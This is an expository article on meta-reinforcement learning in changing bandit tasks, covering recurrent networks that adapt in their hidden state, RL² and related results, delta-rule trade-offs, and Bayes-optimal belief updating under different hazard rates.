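# Meta-reinforcement learning agents that track changing rewards in recurrent activity

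## Changing rewards and two places where learning can happen

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related reward problems until it can quickly learn a new problem of the same family by itself. In a widely studied version, the agent is a recurrent neural network, whose activity at one moment feeds into its activity at the next. The quick learning happens in that activity, while the network's connection strengths stay fixed. Changing rewards are particularly hard for such an agent because what it has learned about them can stop being true.

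*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) analysed data from two rhesus monkeys that worked on a small problem of this kind for 15,500 trials. On each trial the monkey chose between two options, one rewarded with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The two probabilities swapped at some point between the 30th and 50th trials of every 80-trial block. No light or sound marked the swap. The only clue was that the good option, which had already been failing on three trials in ten, began to fail more often.

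### Bandits that change

Statisticians call this a bandit task, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. Each option is an arm that gives a reward with a probability the agent does not know, and the agent sees only the outcome of the arm it chose. An agent that keeps choosing one arm therefore gets no direct information about the other.

Reward probabilities are fixed in the textbook bandit but change in the monkeys' task, which makes it a changing, or restless, bandit. *Generalized non-stationary bandits* (2021) distinguishes restless arms, whose payoffs vary with time, as the weather does, from rested arms, whose payoffs may change when the agent samples them, as when a bird strips a berry bush bare.

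The rewards of restless arms can jump or drift. A jump happens at an unannounced change point, and the hazard rate is the probability per trial that a change point occurs. In a related task for rats, also among Ji-An and colleagues' datasets, the rewards swapped with probability 0.02 on each trial after the first ten of a block, so the average wait after those ten trials was about 50 trials. In the monkeys' task, by contrast, the hazard rate was zero for the first 30 trials of a block and then rose steeply, a pattern that an experienced learner could exploit.

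Drift is gradual change, without sudden jumps. Wei and Srivastava (2018), in *On Abruptly-Changing and Slowly-Varying Multiarmed Bandit Problems*, define it by a limit on how much any arm's average payoff can change from one trial to the next. Volatility is the general term for how fast the reward probabilities change. When they change in jumps, the hazard rate measures volatility.

Volatility is easy to confuse with noise. In *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, Piray and Daw (2021) point out that both produce surprising outcomes but call for opposite responses. A learner should give a new outcome a lot of weight if the surprise comes from change, because the old estimate may be out of date, but little weight if it comes from noise, meaning scatter around a steady average. When rewards are all-or-nothing, an experimenter cannot vary the noise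 separately, because the reward probability alone determines it.

The usual score for a bandit agent is regret, the expected reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm. For changing bandits Wei and Srivastava define the total over T trials as

R(T) = sum over t = 1, …, T of E[μ\*(t) − μ_chosen(t)]

where μ\*(t) is the average payoff of whichever arm is best on trial t, μ_chosen(t) is that of the arm the agent picked, and E is the average over many runs. The benchmark moves when the rewards move. To see why it has to, suppose the monkeys' swap comes exactly halfway through a block, and an agent picks the good arm at the start and never lets go of it. It earns 28 rewards on average in the first half and 12 in the second. That makes 40, which is what random choice would earn. Measured against the best single arm for the whole block, this agent has no regret at all. Against the moving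 benchmark, which earns 56, its regret is 16.

### The delta rule and its trade-off

An agent needs some way of turning outcomes into an estimate of what an arm pays. The delta rule, also known as the Rescorla-Wagner rule, is a very simple one. Let Q be the current estimate and r the latest outcome, 1 for a reward and 0 for none. After each pull of the arm,

Q becomes Q + a(r − Q).

The difference r − Q is the prediction error, and the learning rate a, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of it is added to the estimate. The estimate never changes if a is 0 and equals the last outcome if a is 1.

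The table shows ten pulls of one arm. The arm's true reward probability is 0.7 for the first four pulls and 0.3 from the fifth on, and both estimates start at 0.7.

| Pull | True probability | Outcome | Q at a = 0.1 | Q at a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
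| 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

The miss on pull 2 is bad luck and nothing more. It barely dents the slow estimate, but it halves the fast one. After the change point the slow estimate becomes the problem. Suppose the agent rates the other arm at 0.3 and always picks the arm with the higher estimate. With a = 0.5 it would leave after pull 6. With a = 0.1 it would still prefer the worse arm after pull 10, and each further pull would cost it 0.4 of a reward on average. The fast estimate has not become accurate, though: one lucky win on pull 8 throws it from 0.11 up to 0.55. (An agent using it would already have left by then. The table keeps it on the arm so that both columns cover the same outcomes.)

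Lowering the learning rate a makes the estimate fluctuate less but adjust more slowly after a switch. If the agent keeps pulling the arm, the average error left over from before the switch is 0.4(1 − a)^n after n pulls. That error takes between six and seven pulls to halve at a = 0.1 and one pull at a = 0.5. On an arm with a steady reward probability p, the estimate keeps fluctuating, and its variance settles at a·p(1 − p)/(2 − a). For p = 0.7, the typical error is about 0.11 at a = 0.1 and 0.26 at a = 0.5.

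In *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013) give the example of a stock whose price scatters around $10 and then, perhaps after a court ruling, around $20. A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2 predicts the price very well until the jump, then underestimates it for days. Calculating from the rule, the average shortfall is still $3.28 after five days of new prices. A learning rate that is high just after a change point and falls while prices are stable avoids this problem. Under optimal inference, how far and how fast the rate should vary depends on how often changes occur.

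Hand-designed bandit algorithms have the same dependence. One remedy for outdated estimates is to compute them only from a sliding window of recent trials. Wei and Srivastava prove that, for two algorithms with this kind of limited memory, regret per trial approaches zero in the long run. For rewards that jump, the proof assumes that change points become rarer over time and that the designer knows in advance how quickly they do. The first assumption fails under a constant hazard rate, and no agent can then bring its regret per trial down to zero, because each change causes some regret before the agent has any evidence of it. The second assumption is more awkward in practice because someone has to tell the algorithm about the pace of change. An agent that could learn this from experience would be useful.

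### Recurrent networks

An ordinary feedforward network computes its output from its present input alone. That is little use in a bandit task, where every trial looks the same: the same input would give the same choice probabilities whatever had happened before. A recurrent network has a loop in it. At each time step t it combines the new input x with its own activity from the step before, and the result is a list of numbers, the hidden state h, which it carries forward:

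h_t = f(W·h_(t−1) + U·x_t + b).

W and U are the weights, or connection strengths. The offsets b are counted among the weights, and f is a simple fixed function that keeps the numbers in range. "Hidden" means that h is neither the input nor the output. Another set of weights turns h into a probability for each arm. In a bandit agent, the input is usually the last action and the last reward. The network therefore receives one trial at a time, but its hidden state can depend on everything since the start of play.

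The delta rule is already a recurrent network, about the smallest there could be. Rearranged, it says that

Q_t = (1 − a)·Q_(t−1) + a·r_t

which is a single unit with weight 1 − a on its own past activity and weight a on the reward. Nothing happens to a while the agent plays. Q changes, and whatever the agent has learned about the arm is in Q. Ji-An and colleagues draw this distinction for learning models in general: dynamical variables evolve from trial to trial, and fixed parameters specify how the variables evolve.

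A unit as simple as that has only one learning rate. Units with slightly more machinery can do better. In a gated recurrent unit, a common design, the update is

h_t = (1 − z_t)·h_(t−1) + z_t·c_t

where c_t is a candidate new value and z_t is a number between 0 and 1, the gate, which the unit computes afresh at every step from its input and its previous activity. The gate stands where a stood in the delta rule. It can be small on one trial and large on the next without any change in the weights. Ji-An and colleagues fitted a network with one such unit to a monkey's choices in the swapping task, and the fitted network's learning rate turned out to vary with the strength of its current preference. Their fitting procedure rewarded imitation of the monkey, not the earning of payoffs, so this is evidence about what a tiny recurrent network can express. It leaves open what training for reward would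 produce.

### Weights and activity

A recurrent agent can thus store what it has learned in two places, its weights and its hidden state. The weights hold what many tasks have in common, for instance that one arm is good exactly when the other is bad, or that swaps are rare. In the outer loop, a training algorithm adjusts the weights slowly over thousands of episodes, each of which is one run of play on one sampled task. The hidden state holds information about the current episode, such as which arm seems to be better now, and it can change on every trial. The trained network's fast learning in the hidden state is the inner loop.

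Switching off the outer loop is a simple way to tell the two apart. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on 20,000 episodes of a two-armed bandit, each 100 trials long with freshly drawn reward probabilities. They then froze the weights by setting the training algorithm's learning rate to zero, and ran the network on 300 new episodes, resetting the hidden state at the start of each. The network still came to favor the better arm, with less regret than two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for that problem. These scores are averages over the best five of 100 training settings, so they show what the method can achieve rather than how a typical run performs. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance.

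Because the weights were frozen and the hidden state was reset, anything the network learned about the new arms had to come from its inputs during the episode and be held in its activity. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, repeated the experiment and averaged the hidden state over 100 episodes for each of several reward probabilities. The activity always started at the same point and ended in different regions depending on the first arm's reward probability.

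In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) used an even simpler bandit, in which one arm always pays, the other never does, and the agent gets ten pulls. The trained network averaged 9.5 rewards, the expected total from one random guess followed by nine correct choices. They also trained a second network, resetting its hidden state after every pull and giving it the identity of the paying arm from the second pull on. It scored the same. Knowledge of the paying arm is therefore enough to explain what the hidden state contributed, at least in a task with only two possibilities and no noise.

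Testing a network with frozen weights shows where adaptation happens, but little about how good it is. A fixed rule that repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a miss also adapts without changing its parameters. It needs to remember only the last trial, and it would follow the swap in the monkeys' task. When two arms give rewards with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the rule chooses the better arm on 70% of trials and averages 0.58 rewards per trial, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.7 for an agent that always knows the better arm. A trained network has to beat this rule before the claim that it has learned a learning procedure becomes interesting.

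In the frozen-weight experiments described so far, the reward probabilities stayed fixed within each episode, so the networks had to learn them only once per episode. Training on such tasks gives an agent no incentive to keep checking an arm it has settled on. Training on tasks with changing rewards might provide that incentive, but the agent may then learn to handle only the changes included in its training. Alver and Precup cite an agent that had learned to steer a simulated ant robot forwards but could not steer it backwards. They regard such failures as expected, since walking backwards was never among its training tasks.

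Can training on many changing tasks produce an agent that updates its outdated estimates while its weights stay fixed? Does this ability extend to kinds of change that were absent from training?

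## How a recurrent network is trained to learn within an episode

Wang and colleagues trained their network with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that has no special provision for producing a learner. What turns the result into one is the supply of tasks, the network's inputs and the moments at which its memory starts afresh. On the two-armed bandit, one pass through the outer loop goes like this:

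1. Draw a new task: for each arm, pick a reward probability at random between 0 and 1. The network never sees these numbers.
2. Reset the hidden state to its starting value.
3. Give the network its last action, the reward that followed and the number of the current trial.
4. Let the network update its hidden state and output a probability for each arm, along with a forecast of the reward still to come. Choose an arm at random according to those probabilities.
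5. Pay out the reward, if any, and repeat from step 3 until 100 trials are over.
6. Only now, after the last trial, adjust the weights so that choices that led to more reward than forecast become more likely. Then start again with a new task.

The network needs its previous choice as an input because a reward is uninformative without a record of which arm produced it. The network cannot recover that choice from its own activity, because the final choice is a random draw made outside it. The trial number helps the network time its exploration, since trying an uncertain arm is more useful on trial 5, with 95 trials left to use the result, than on trial 99.

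### The training objective

The algorithm in step 6 is called advantage actor-critic. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version that runs many copies of the agent in parallel; for bandits, Wang and colleagues used a single copy. The "actor" is the part of the network that outputs the choice probabilities π, and the "critic" is the part that outputs the forecast v. After an episode of T trials, the algorithm moves the weights a small step in the direction that increases

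J = sum over t = 1, …, T of [A_t · log π(a_t | h_t) − β_v · (R_t − v_t)² + β_e · H_t].

Here a_t is the arm chosen on trial t and h_t is the hidden state at that moment. The other symbols are:

- R_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …, the return. It adds up the rewards from trial t to the end of the episode, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.
- A_t = R_t − v_t, the advantage. It measures how much better things went than the critic forecast. The algorithm treats it as a fixed number when it works out the effect of the first term on the weights.
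- H_t, the entropy of the choice probabilities. It is highest when both arms are equally likely and zero when one choice is certain.

The first term makes a choice more likely if the advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. Suppose that on trial 50 the critic predicts 30 more rewards and the agent then collects 35. Ignoring the discount, the advantage is 5, and the update makes the same choice a little more likely after a similar history. If both arms give frequent rewards, the return is high whatever the agent does, and without subtracting the prediction, the update would make every choice in that episode more likely.

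The second term trains the critic to predict more accurately, and Wang and colleagues gave it a weight β_v of 0.05. The entropy term keeps the network from settling on one strategy too early, and they lowered its weight β_e from 1 to 0 during training.

Nothing in J explicitly rewards exploration, which means choosing an arm to gain information. The incentive comes from the return, which includes what the agent later earns by using that information. Wang and colleagues showed this with an eleven-armed bandit. Nine arms paid 1 and a target arm paid 5. The eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and its payout encoded the target's position, so 0.2 meant that arm 2 was the target. The target's position varied between episodes, each of which lasted five pulls.

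Pulling the informative arm first yields an average reward of 0.55, compared with 1.4 for a random pick among the other ten. But the agent can then pull the target four times, for an expected total of 20.55, compared with 11 for searching the other arms until the target turns up. The trained network pulled the informative arm once and then the target. With γ at zero, training would not have favored that first pull, because only the immediate reward would have counted.

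### How an update reaches the memory

The choice on trial 50 may depend on a reward from trial 10. For training to strengthen that link, the update has to reach the weights that stored the reward 40 trials earlier. Backpropagation through time does this. It lays the network out as a chain of copies with identical weights, one copy per trial, and works backwards from each choice with the chain rule of calculus. The effect of h_10 on h_50, for instance, is a product of 40 factors:

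∂h_50/∂h_10 = ∂h_50/∂h_49 · ∂h_49/∂h_48 · … · ∂h_11/∂h_10.

For a single unit, these factors are plain numbers. If each is 0.9, only about 1.5% of the effect survives 40 steps, so training only weakly reinforces remembering the reward. Wang and colleagues therefore used 48 long short-term memory (LSTM) units. Each has a memory cell that passes its value to itself with a weight of one, so the value neither fades nor grows. Gates similar to the one in the gated recurrent unit control what enters and leaves the cell. In the bandit experiment, the chain covered all 100 trials of an episode, so credit could in principle reach back to the first pull.

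In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) explain why a standard algorithm, applied in this way, can produce a learner. They treat the identity of the current task as a hidden part of the environment. The outer loop then solves a single problem in which the agent can earn more reward by using its history to infer the task. The best policy for this problem is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy earns more on average over the training distribution, given only the history so far. Training pushes the network towards that policy but is not guaranteed to reach it.

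### Results on bandits with fixed probabilities

After two million training pulls, Wang and colleagues' network beat two hand-designed algorithms, which work as follows:

- UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", adds a bonus to each arm's average payoff so far and picks the highest sum. The bonus is large for arms it has rarely tried.
- Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each arm's payoff, draws one value at random from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw.

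The Gittins index, which scores each arm by combining its expected payoff with the value of what further pulls could reveal, did better than the network. The index is optimal for an endless game in which later rewards count for less, as Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) state in *RL²*. Wang and colleagues less accurately call it optimal for games of fixed length. Over 100 trials it is a very strong competitor, but another method could still beat it.

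Wang and colleagues picked the five training settings that performed best on half of the test episodes and scored them on the other half, so luck in the selection does not inflate the result.

Duan and colleagues developed nearly the same method in parallel. They call it RL² because it uses one reinforcement learning algorithm to learn another. Their network had 256 gated recurrent units, and they trained it with a different outer-loop algorithm, trust region policy optimization. They varied the number of arms and the length of the game, so their results are more informative about the method's limits. The table gives the total reward for four of their nine combinations, averaged over 1,000 bandits. "Greedy" always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far.

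| Pulls | Arms | Random | Greedy | Thompson | UCB | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With only ten pulls, greedy choice does almost as well as any other method, so the test is too short to show which learners are good. With 100 pulls, RL² matches or slightly beats the best algorithms. One reason, according to Duan and colleagues, is that designers of bandit algorithms mostly aim for low regret over the very long run, which leaves some room for improvement in short games.

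With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network trained by RL² scores well below the Gittins index. To find the cause, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the index's choices, and it scored as well as the index. The network can therefore implement a better learning procedure than the one RL² found, so the shortfall comes from the outer loop.

### Removing the reward from the input

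Training uses the reward both in the objective J, which changes the weights, and as an input to the network. When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward input, the network performed at chance. With two arms whose reward probabilities are drawn independently, the better arm gives a reward on 2/3 of trials on average and a random choice on 1/2, so a network at chance earns about 17 fewer rewards per 100 trials than one that always chooses the better arm.

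Without its reward input, the network was bound to fail this task. Each episode has new reward probabilities and neither arm is better on average, so the network's past actions and the trial number give no information about which arm is better now, however long it trains. The test still checks that this information does not leak in some other way, and it confirms that updating within an episode comes from the network's response to its reward input. It does not show how elaborate that response is, because even a rule that remembers only the last trial would fail without the reward.

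### Origins and later forms

Wang and colleagues took their set-up from Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell's *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001), in which the network learned from correct answers instead of rewards. At each step, the network received a number x and had to output y, the value of an unknown function at x. On the next step, it received the correct y along with a new x. The function changed between training sequences but always came from the same family. After training, the network could learn new functions from that family with its weights held constant.

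A companion paper, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, explains the reasoning behind this. Any recurrent network, even one with random weights, is a learning procedure, though a very inefficient one, and gradient descent on the weights can improve it. Of the recurrent designs they tried, only the LSTM was fully successful.

One trained network had learned to identify any of the 16 logical functions of two inputs, such as AND and OR, from about ten examples. Its memory cells held a four-digit binary code for the current function. Another network, trained on a family of functions with three adjustable parameters, held three continuous values in its memory cells. In both cases, the memory had come to reflect the structure of the task family, although the network was never given that structure.

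Learning from rewards is harder than learning from correct answers. A network that receives the correct answer after every step gets the same feedback whatever it does, but a bandit agent gets feedback only on the arm it chose, so it has to learn how to gather data as well as how to use it.

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) traces the method from RL² to the Adaptive Agent, a large general-purpose agent from Google DeepMind. Like RL², it trains slowly across tasks and adapts quickly within them. Its developers added an automated curriculum, which selects suitable training tasks as the agent improves, and distillation, in which a new network learns from a trained one.

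### Fast learning in the weights

The inner loop does not have to store its results in activity. Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen (2022), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks*, built an agent called MetODS that stores them in connection strengths which change at every time step. The agent receives the current state, its last action and its last reward, and converts them into a pattern of activity v. It then alternates between two operations:

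- read: pass v through the current weights W to get a new pattern, σ(W·v), where σ is a fixed function like f in the recurrent network;
- write: change each weight W_ij in proportion to α_ij · v_i · v_j, so that the connection between two units changes most when both are strongly active.

The outer loop sets the coefficients α and a few numbers that determine how strongly old and new values mix, all of which stay fixed after training. The fast weights W start each episode from an initial setting and then serve as the hidden state. One advantage is greater capacity, since 20 units hold 20 activity values but have 400 connections among them.

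Chalvidal and colleagues compared MetODS with RL² in random mazes, where the agent saw only the nine squares around it and was moved to a random position each time it reached the target. In 100 steps, MetODS collected 86.5 points on average and RL² collected 77.7, a modest difference given the reported spread of about 47 points for both. MAML, whose inner loop adjusts the weights by gradient steps, collected only 15. It needs a batch of experience before each update, whereas the other two adapt at every step.

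### What resets teach

Duan and colleagues also trained RL² agents on mazes, with two runs through each maze. They call each run an episode and the pair a trial. The hidden state carried over from the first run to the second but not to the next maze. The objective counted the reward from both runs, so an agent could get more reward by remembering where the target was. Successful runs took 52.4 steps on average the first time and 39.1 the second. The agent sometimes forgot where it had found the target and searched for it again. These figures are from the best training run, and results varied a lot with the network's random starting weights.

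In all these experiments, the experimenters reset the agent exactly when the task changed. Each reset cleared out information that had just become useless, so the agent never had to discover a change by itself.

With fixed reward probabilities it would even be a mistake to watch for changes. Old outcomes are as informative as new ones, so the best estimate weighs them all equally. If every reward probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, the best estimate after s rewards in n pulls is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Written as a delta rule, this is

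Q_n = Q_(n−1) + (r_n − Q_(n−1))/(n + 2),

with a learning rate that falls from 1/3 on the first pull to 1/102 on the hundredth. Younger and colleagues found a hint of something similar in a network that had learned to learn quadratic functions. One of its internal signals was roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples since the start of the sequence. They believed that the network used it to give early errors more influence.

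Such a learner does badly if the rewards change. Suppose an arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 for the first 50 pulls and 0.3 after that. The expected estimate is 0.69 at the change point and takes another 50 pulls to fall to 0.5. With a delta rule that has a constant learning rate of 0.1, it falls below 0.5 in seven pulls. A trained network only approximates the equal-weight average and may forget faster, but training on fixed probabilities never penalizes it for forgetting too slowly.

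To create that penalty, the experimenter has to let the rewards change between resets, as Wang and colleagues did in another experiment in the same paper. The agent then has to recognize a change from the outcomes alone. This is easy when feedback is exact. Younger and colleagues switched to a new logical function every 256 examples, and the network's error rose sharply at each switch and quickly fell again. They do not mention whether they reset the memory at those points, but a network that has identified the function would hardly need a reset, since a single wrong prediction proves that the function has changed. Recognizing a change is harder in a bandit task because even a good arm sometimes misses. An arm that gives a reward 70% of the time will miss three times in a row in about one of every 37 sets of three pulls, and an agent that abandoned it each time would often be leaving the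 better arm.

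## What an ideal learner does when rewards can change

How many misses in a row should make an agent leave an arm depends on how often the rewards change, and for a simple task one can calculate the number exactly. Suppose one arm gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and the two swap with probability h, the hazard rate, before each trial. A learner that knows these three numbers, but not which arm is currently good, can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities with new evidence, to calculate how likely each arm is to be the good one.

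### Two misses or four

The learner has to keep track of a single number, b, the probability that the arm it is playing is the good one. This belief changes in two steps on each trial. First, the arms may have swapped since the last outcome. The current arm is good if it was good and no swap occurred, or if it was bad and a swap did occur, so

b becomes (1 − h)·b + h·(1 − b).

The learner then updates b based on the outcome, and the update is simplest in terms of the odds, b/(1 − b). A reward is four times as likely from the good arm as from the bad one, so it multiplies the odds by 4. A miss is four times as likely from the bad arm, so it divides them by 4.

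If h = 0.04, a swap happens every 25 trials on average. During a long run of rewards, b never reaches 1 because the first step, which allows for a swap, lowers it before every trial. It settles at 0.947 before each trial and 0.986 after each reward. A miss then lowers the odds from about 18 to 4.5, which makes b 0.818. Allowing for a swap before the next trial lowers b to 0.96 × 0.818 + 0.04 × 0.182 = 0.793, or odds of 3.83. A second miss lowers the odds to 0.96 and b to 0.489. The other arm is now more likely to be the good one, so the learner should switch.

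With h = 0.004, or one swap in 250 trials, the same calculation takes four misses:

| Outcome | b before, h = 0.04 | b after, h = 0.04 | b before, h = 0.004 | b after, h = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of many rewards | 0.947 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| First miss | 0.947 | 0.818 | 0.995 | 0.979 |
| Second miss | 0.793 | 0.489 | 0.975 | 0.908 |
| Third miss | – | – | 0.904 | 0.703 |
| Fourth miss | – | – | 0.701 | 0.370 |

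Both learners see the same outcomes and reason correctly, but they disagree because they assume different rates of change. At h = 0.04 the odds against a swap before any given trial are 24 to 1, and at h = 0.004 they are 249 to 1. Each miss multiplies the odds in favor of a swap by 4. Four misses give a factor of 256, just enough to outweigh 249. Two misses give only 16, which is less than 24, but the swap could also have come right before the second miss, or a little before the first, with a lucky reward or two from the bad arm in between. Adding up these possibilities makes a swap more likely than not.

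A learner that assumes h = 0 adapts very slowly, like the equal-weight average for fixed rewards. After 40 rewards and 10 misses from one option, it will keep choosing the same option until further misses outnumber further rewards by 30.

A learner earns less reward if it assumes a swap rate that is too high or too low. Even the good arm goes unrewarded on both trials in 1 of every 25 pairs. If swaps come every 250 trials, a learner that assumes h = 0.04 will mistake such misses for swaps and leave the good arm several times between actual swaps. A learner that assumes h = 0.004 when swaps come every 25 trials will stay too long on the bad arm after each swap.

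The ideal learner forecasts the current arm's reward as 0.2 + 0.6b. To compare it with a delta rule, we can compute its effective learning rate by dividing the change in this forecast from one trial to the next by the prediction error. At h = 0.04, the rate is 0.12 for the first miss and 0.27 for the second. At h = 0.004, the rates for the four misses are 0.01, 0.05, 0.16 and 0.32. The rate rises even though h stays the same, because each further miss makes a swap more plausible. A delta rule with a fixed learning rate cannot reproduce this rise.

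The same two steps, a possible change and then the evidence, work for any finite number of hidden states. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, give the general form:

new b(s′) = η · P(outcome | s′, action) · sum over s of P(s′ | s, action)·b(s),

where s and s′ are the old and new hidden states and η scales the beliefs so that they add up to 1.

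Exact calculation becomes laborious when a jump can take the rewards to any value, because the learner then needs a probability for every possible time of the last change point. Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025), in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, describe a shortcut that they call the reduced Bayesian model. It is a delta rule with a learning rate of ω + u − ω·u. Here u is the share of the learner's uncertainty about the next outcome that comes from its own imprecise estimate, and ω is the probability that a change point came just before the latest outcome:

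ω = h·p_new / (h·p_new + (1 − h)·p_old).

The outcome had probability p_new if there was a change and p_old if there was none. When ω is close to 1, so is the learning rate, and the learner discards almost all of its old estimate. A higher hazard rate raises ω after every outcome, so the learner should update faster when changes are frequent.

### Why training leads towards Bayes' rule

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why training pushes a meta-trained network towards these formulas, even though nobody programs them in. The argument is simplest for a predictor, a network that reads a sequence of outcomes and gives a probability for the next one. The training penalty is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the outcome that occurred.

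Suppose that half of the training sequences come from an arm that gives a reward with probability 0.8 and half from an arm that gives one with probability 0.2, with no swaps. On average, 50 of every 100 sequences begin with a reward, 40 from the first arm and 10 from the second. Another reward follows in 32 of the 40 and 2 of the 10, for a total of 34. The next outcome after one reward is therefore a reward 68% of the time, and the network minimizes its loss by predicting 0.68. Bayes' rule gives the same number. After one reward, the probability of the better arm is 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The network can learn this without labels for the arms, because drawing a task at random and then drawing outcomes from it produces data whose frequencies agree with Bayes' rule, and the network only has to fit those frequencies.

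The general version takes a few lines. Let w_k be the share of task k in training and p_k(x) the probability that task k produces the sequence x. The training data then follow the mixture

m(x) = sum over k of w_k·p_k(x).

If the network gives the sequence probability q(x), its expected excess log loss compared with the mixture is

E[log m(x) − log q(x)] = sum over x of m(x)·log(m(x)/q(x)).

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from m to q, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and m are identical. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) points out that this makes the mixture the one best predictor on average. The network's expected loss is the KL divergence plus the mixture's own loss. Training cannot change the mixture's loss, so any reduction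 in expected loss brings the network's predictions closer to the mixture.

"Mixture" may suggest a fixed average, but its predictions adapt to the data. Dividing m(x followed by the next outcome) by m(x) gives

m(next | x) = sum over k of w_k(x)·p_k(next | x), with w_k(x) = w_k·p_k(x)/m(x).

The weights w_k(x) are the probabilities of the tasks after the sequence x, exactly as Bayes' rule would compute them.

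The derivation also holds when rewards change within a task. Each task can have its own schedule of change points, and the mixture then averages over all schedules, weighted by how often each occurred in training. If the hazard rate was always 0.04, the best predictor revises its belief as in the left half of the table above. If the hazard rate varied between tasks, the mixture also averages over hazard rates, and a long stretch without surprises shifts weight towards the low ones.

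Genewein and colleagues show that the mixture's log loss over a whole sequence exceeds that of a predictor designed for task k by at most log(1/w_k), where w_k is the task's share of training. For a task that made up a thousandth of training, this limit is about 10 bits, however long the sequence. For a task that never appeared in training, w_k is zero and the result gives no finite limit.

### Two conditions, and memory

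According to Genewein and colleagues, a trained network behaves like the mixture only if some setting of its weights represents the ideal solution and training finds that setting.

The first is usually the lesser worry. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, note that a wide enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. For change points there is a more specific result about transformers, networks that look back over the stored sequence instead of carrying forward a hidden state. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, prove that a transformer can come as close as desired to the Bayesian prediction for a linear relationship that changes once at an unknown time. Their construction works in steps:

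1. Compute running sums of the data up to each point.
2. For each possible change point, subtract the sum up to that point from the total, which leaves a summary of the data since then.
3. From each summary, work out a prediction and how well that change point explains the data.
4. Average the predictions, giving more weight to the change points that explain the data better.

The number of attention heads, the parts of the network that look up earlier positions, grows with the number of possible change points. Dudley and colleagues also trained transformers on sequences of 30 examples, with one change between the 10th and the 20th, and the predictions closely followed the Bayesian average. Before the change, these transformers predicted less accurately than one that was given the time of the change in advance, because they had to allow for a change at an unknown time.

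Binz and colleagues know of no such proof for the second condition, that training reaches the optimum, and they cite a reported case in which it did not. In another example, the network of Duan and colleagues did worse than the Gittins index with 50 arms, even though it could learn to imitate the index.

The first condition requires memory, because the mixture's weights depend on the history. Genewein and colleagues prove that if two tasks differ permanently in what they produce, no memoryless model of any size can approach the mixture's predictions on both. By the same argument, no model limited to a fixed window of recent outcomes can match the mixture perfectly, though a longer window should help. A rule that switches after every miss remembers only one outcome, so it cannot wait for a second or fourth miss before switching.

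### From prediction to choice

A bandit agent, unlike a predictor, influences its own data, but it can still weight the possible tasks by its history. Ortega and colleagues add that only the outcomes should change these weights. The agent chose its past actions without knowing the task, so those actions provide no further evidence about it.

The Bayes-optimal policy uses the weights to pick the action with the highest expected total future reward, including the value that information gained now will have later.

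Choosing an arm is easy in the two-armed example. Because the arms mirror each other, a miss on one is exactly as informative as a reward on the other. The agent learns the same amount whichever arm it plays, so it can choose the one that is more likely to be good.

The problem is harder when arms change independently. Suppose each arm switches between a good and a bad state with probability h per trial. While the agent leaves an arm alone, its estimate of the probability that the arm is good drifts back towards one half, and the distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2h on every trial. This distance halves in a little over eight trials at h = 0.04 and in about 86 at h = 0.004. The ideal agent therefore has to decide when checking a neglected arm is worth the risk of missing a reward.

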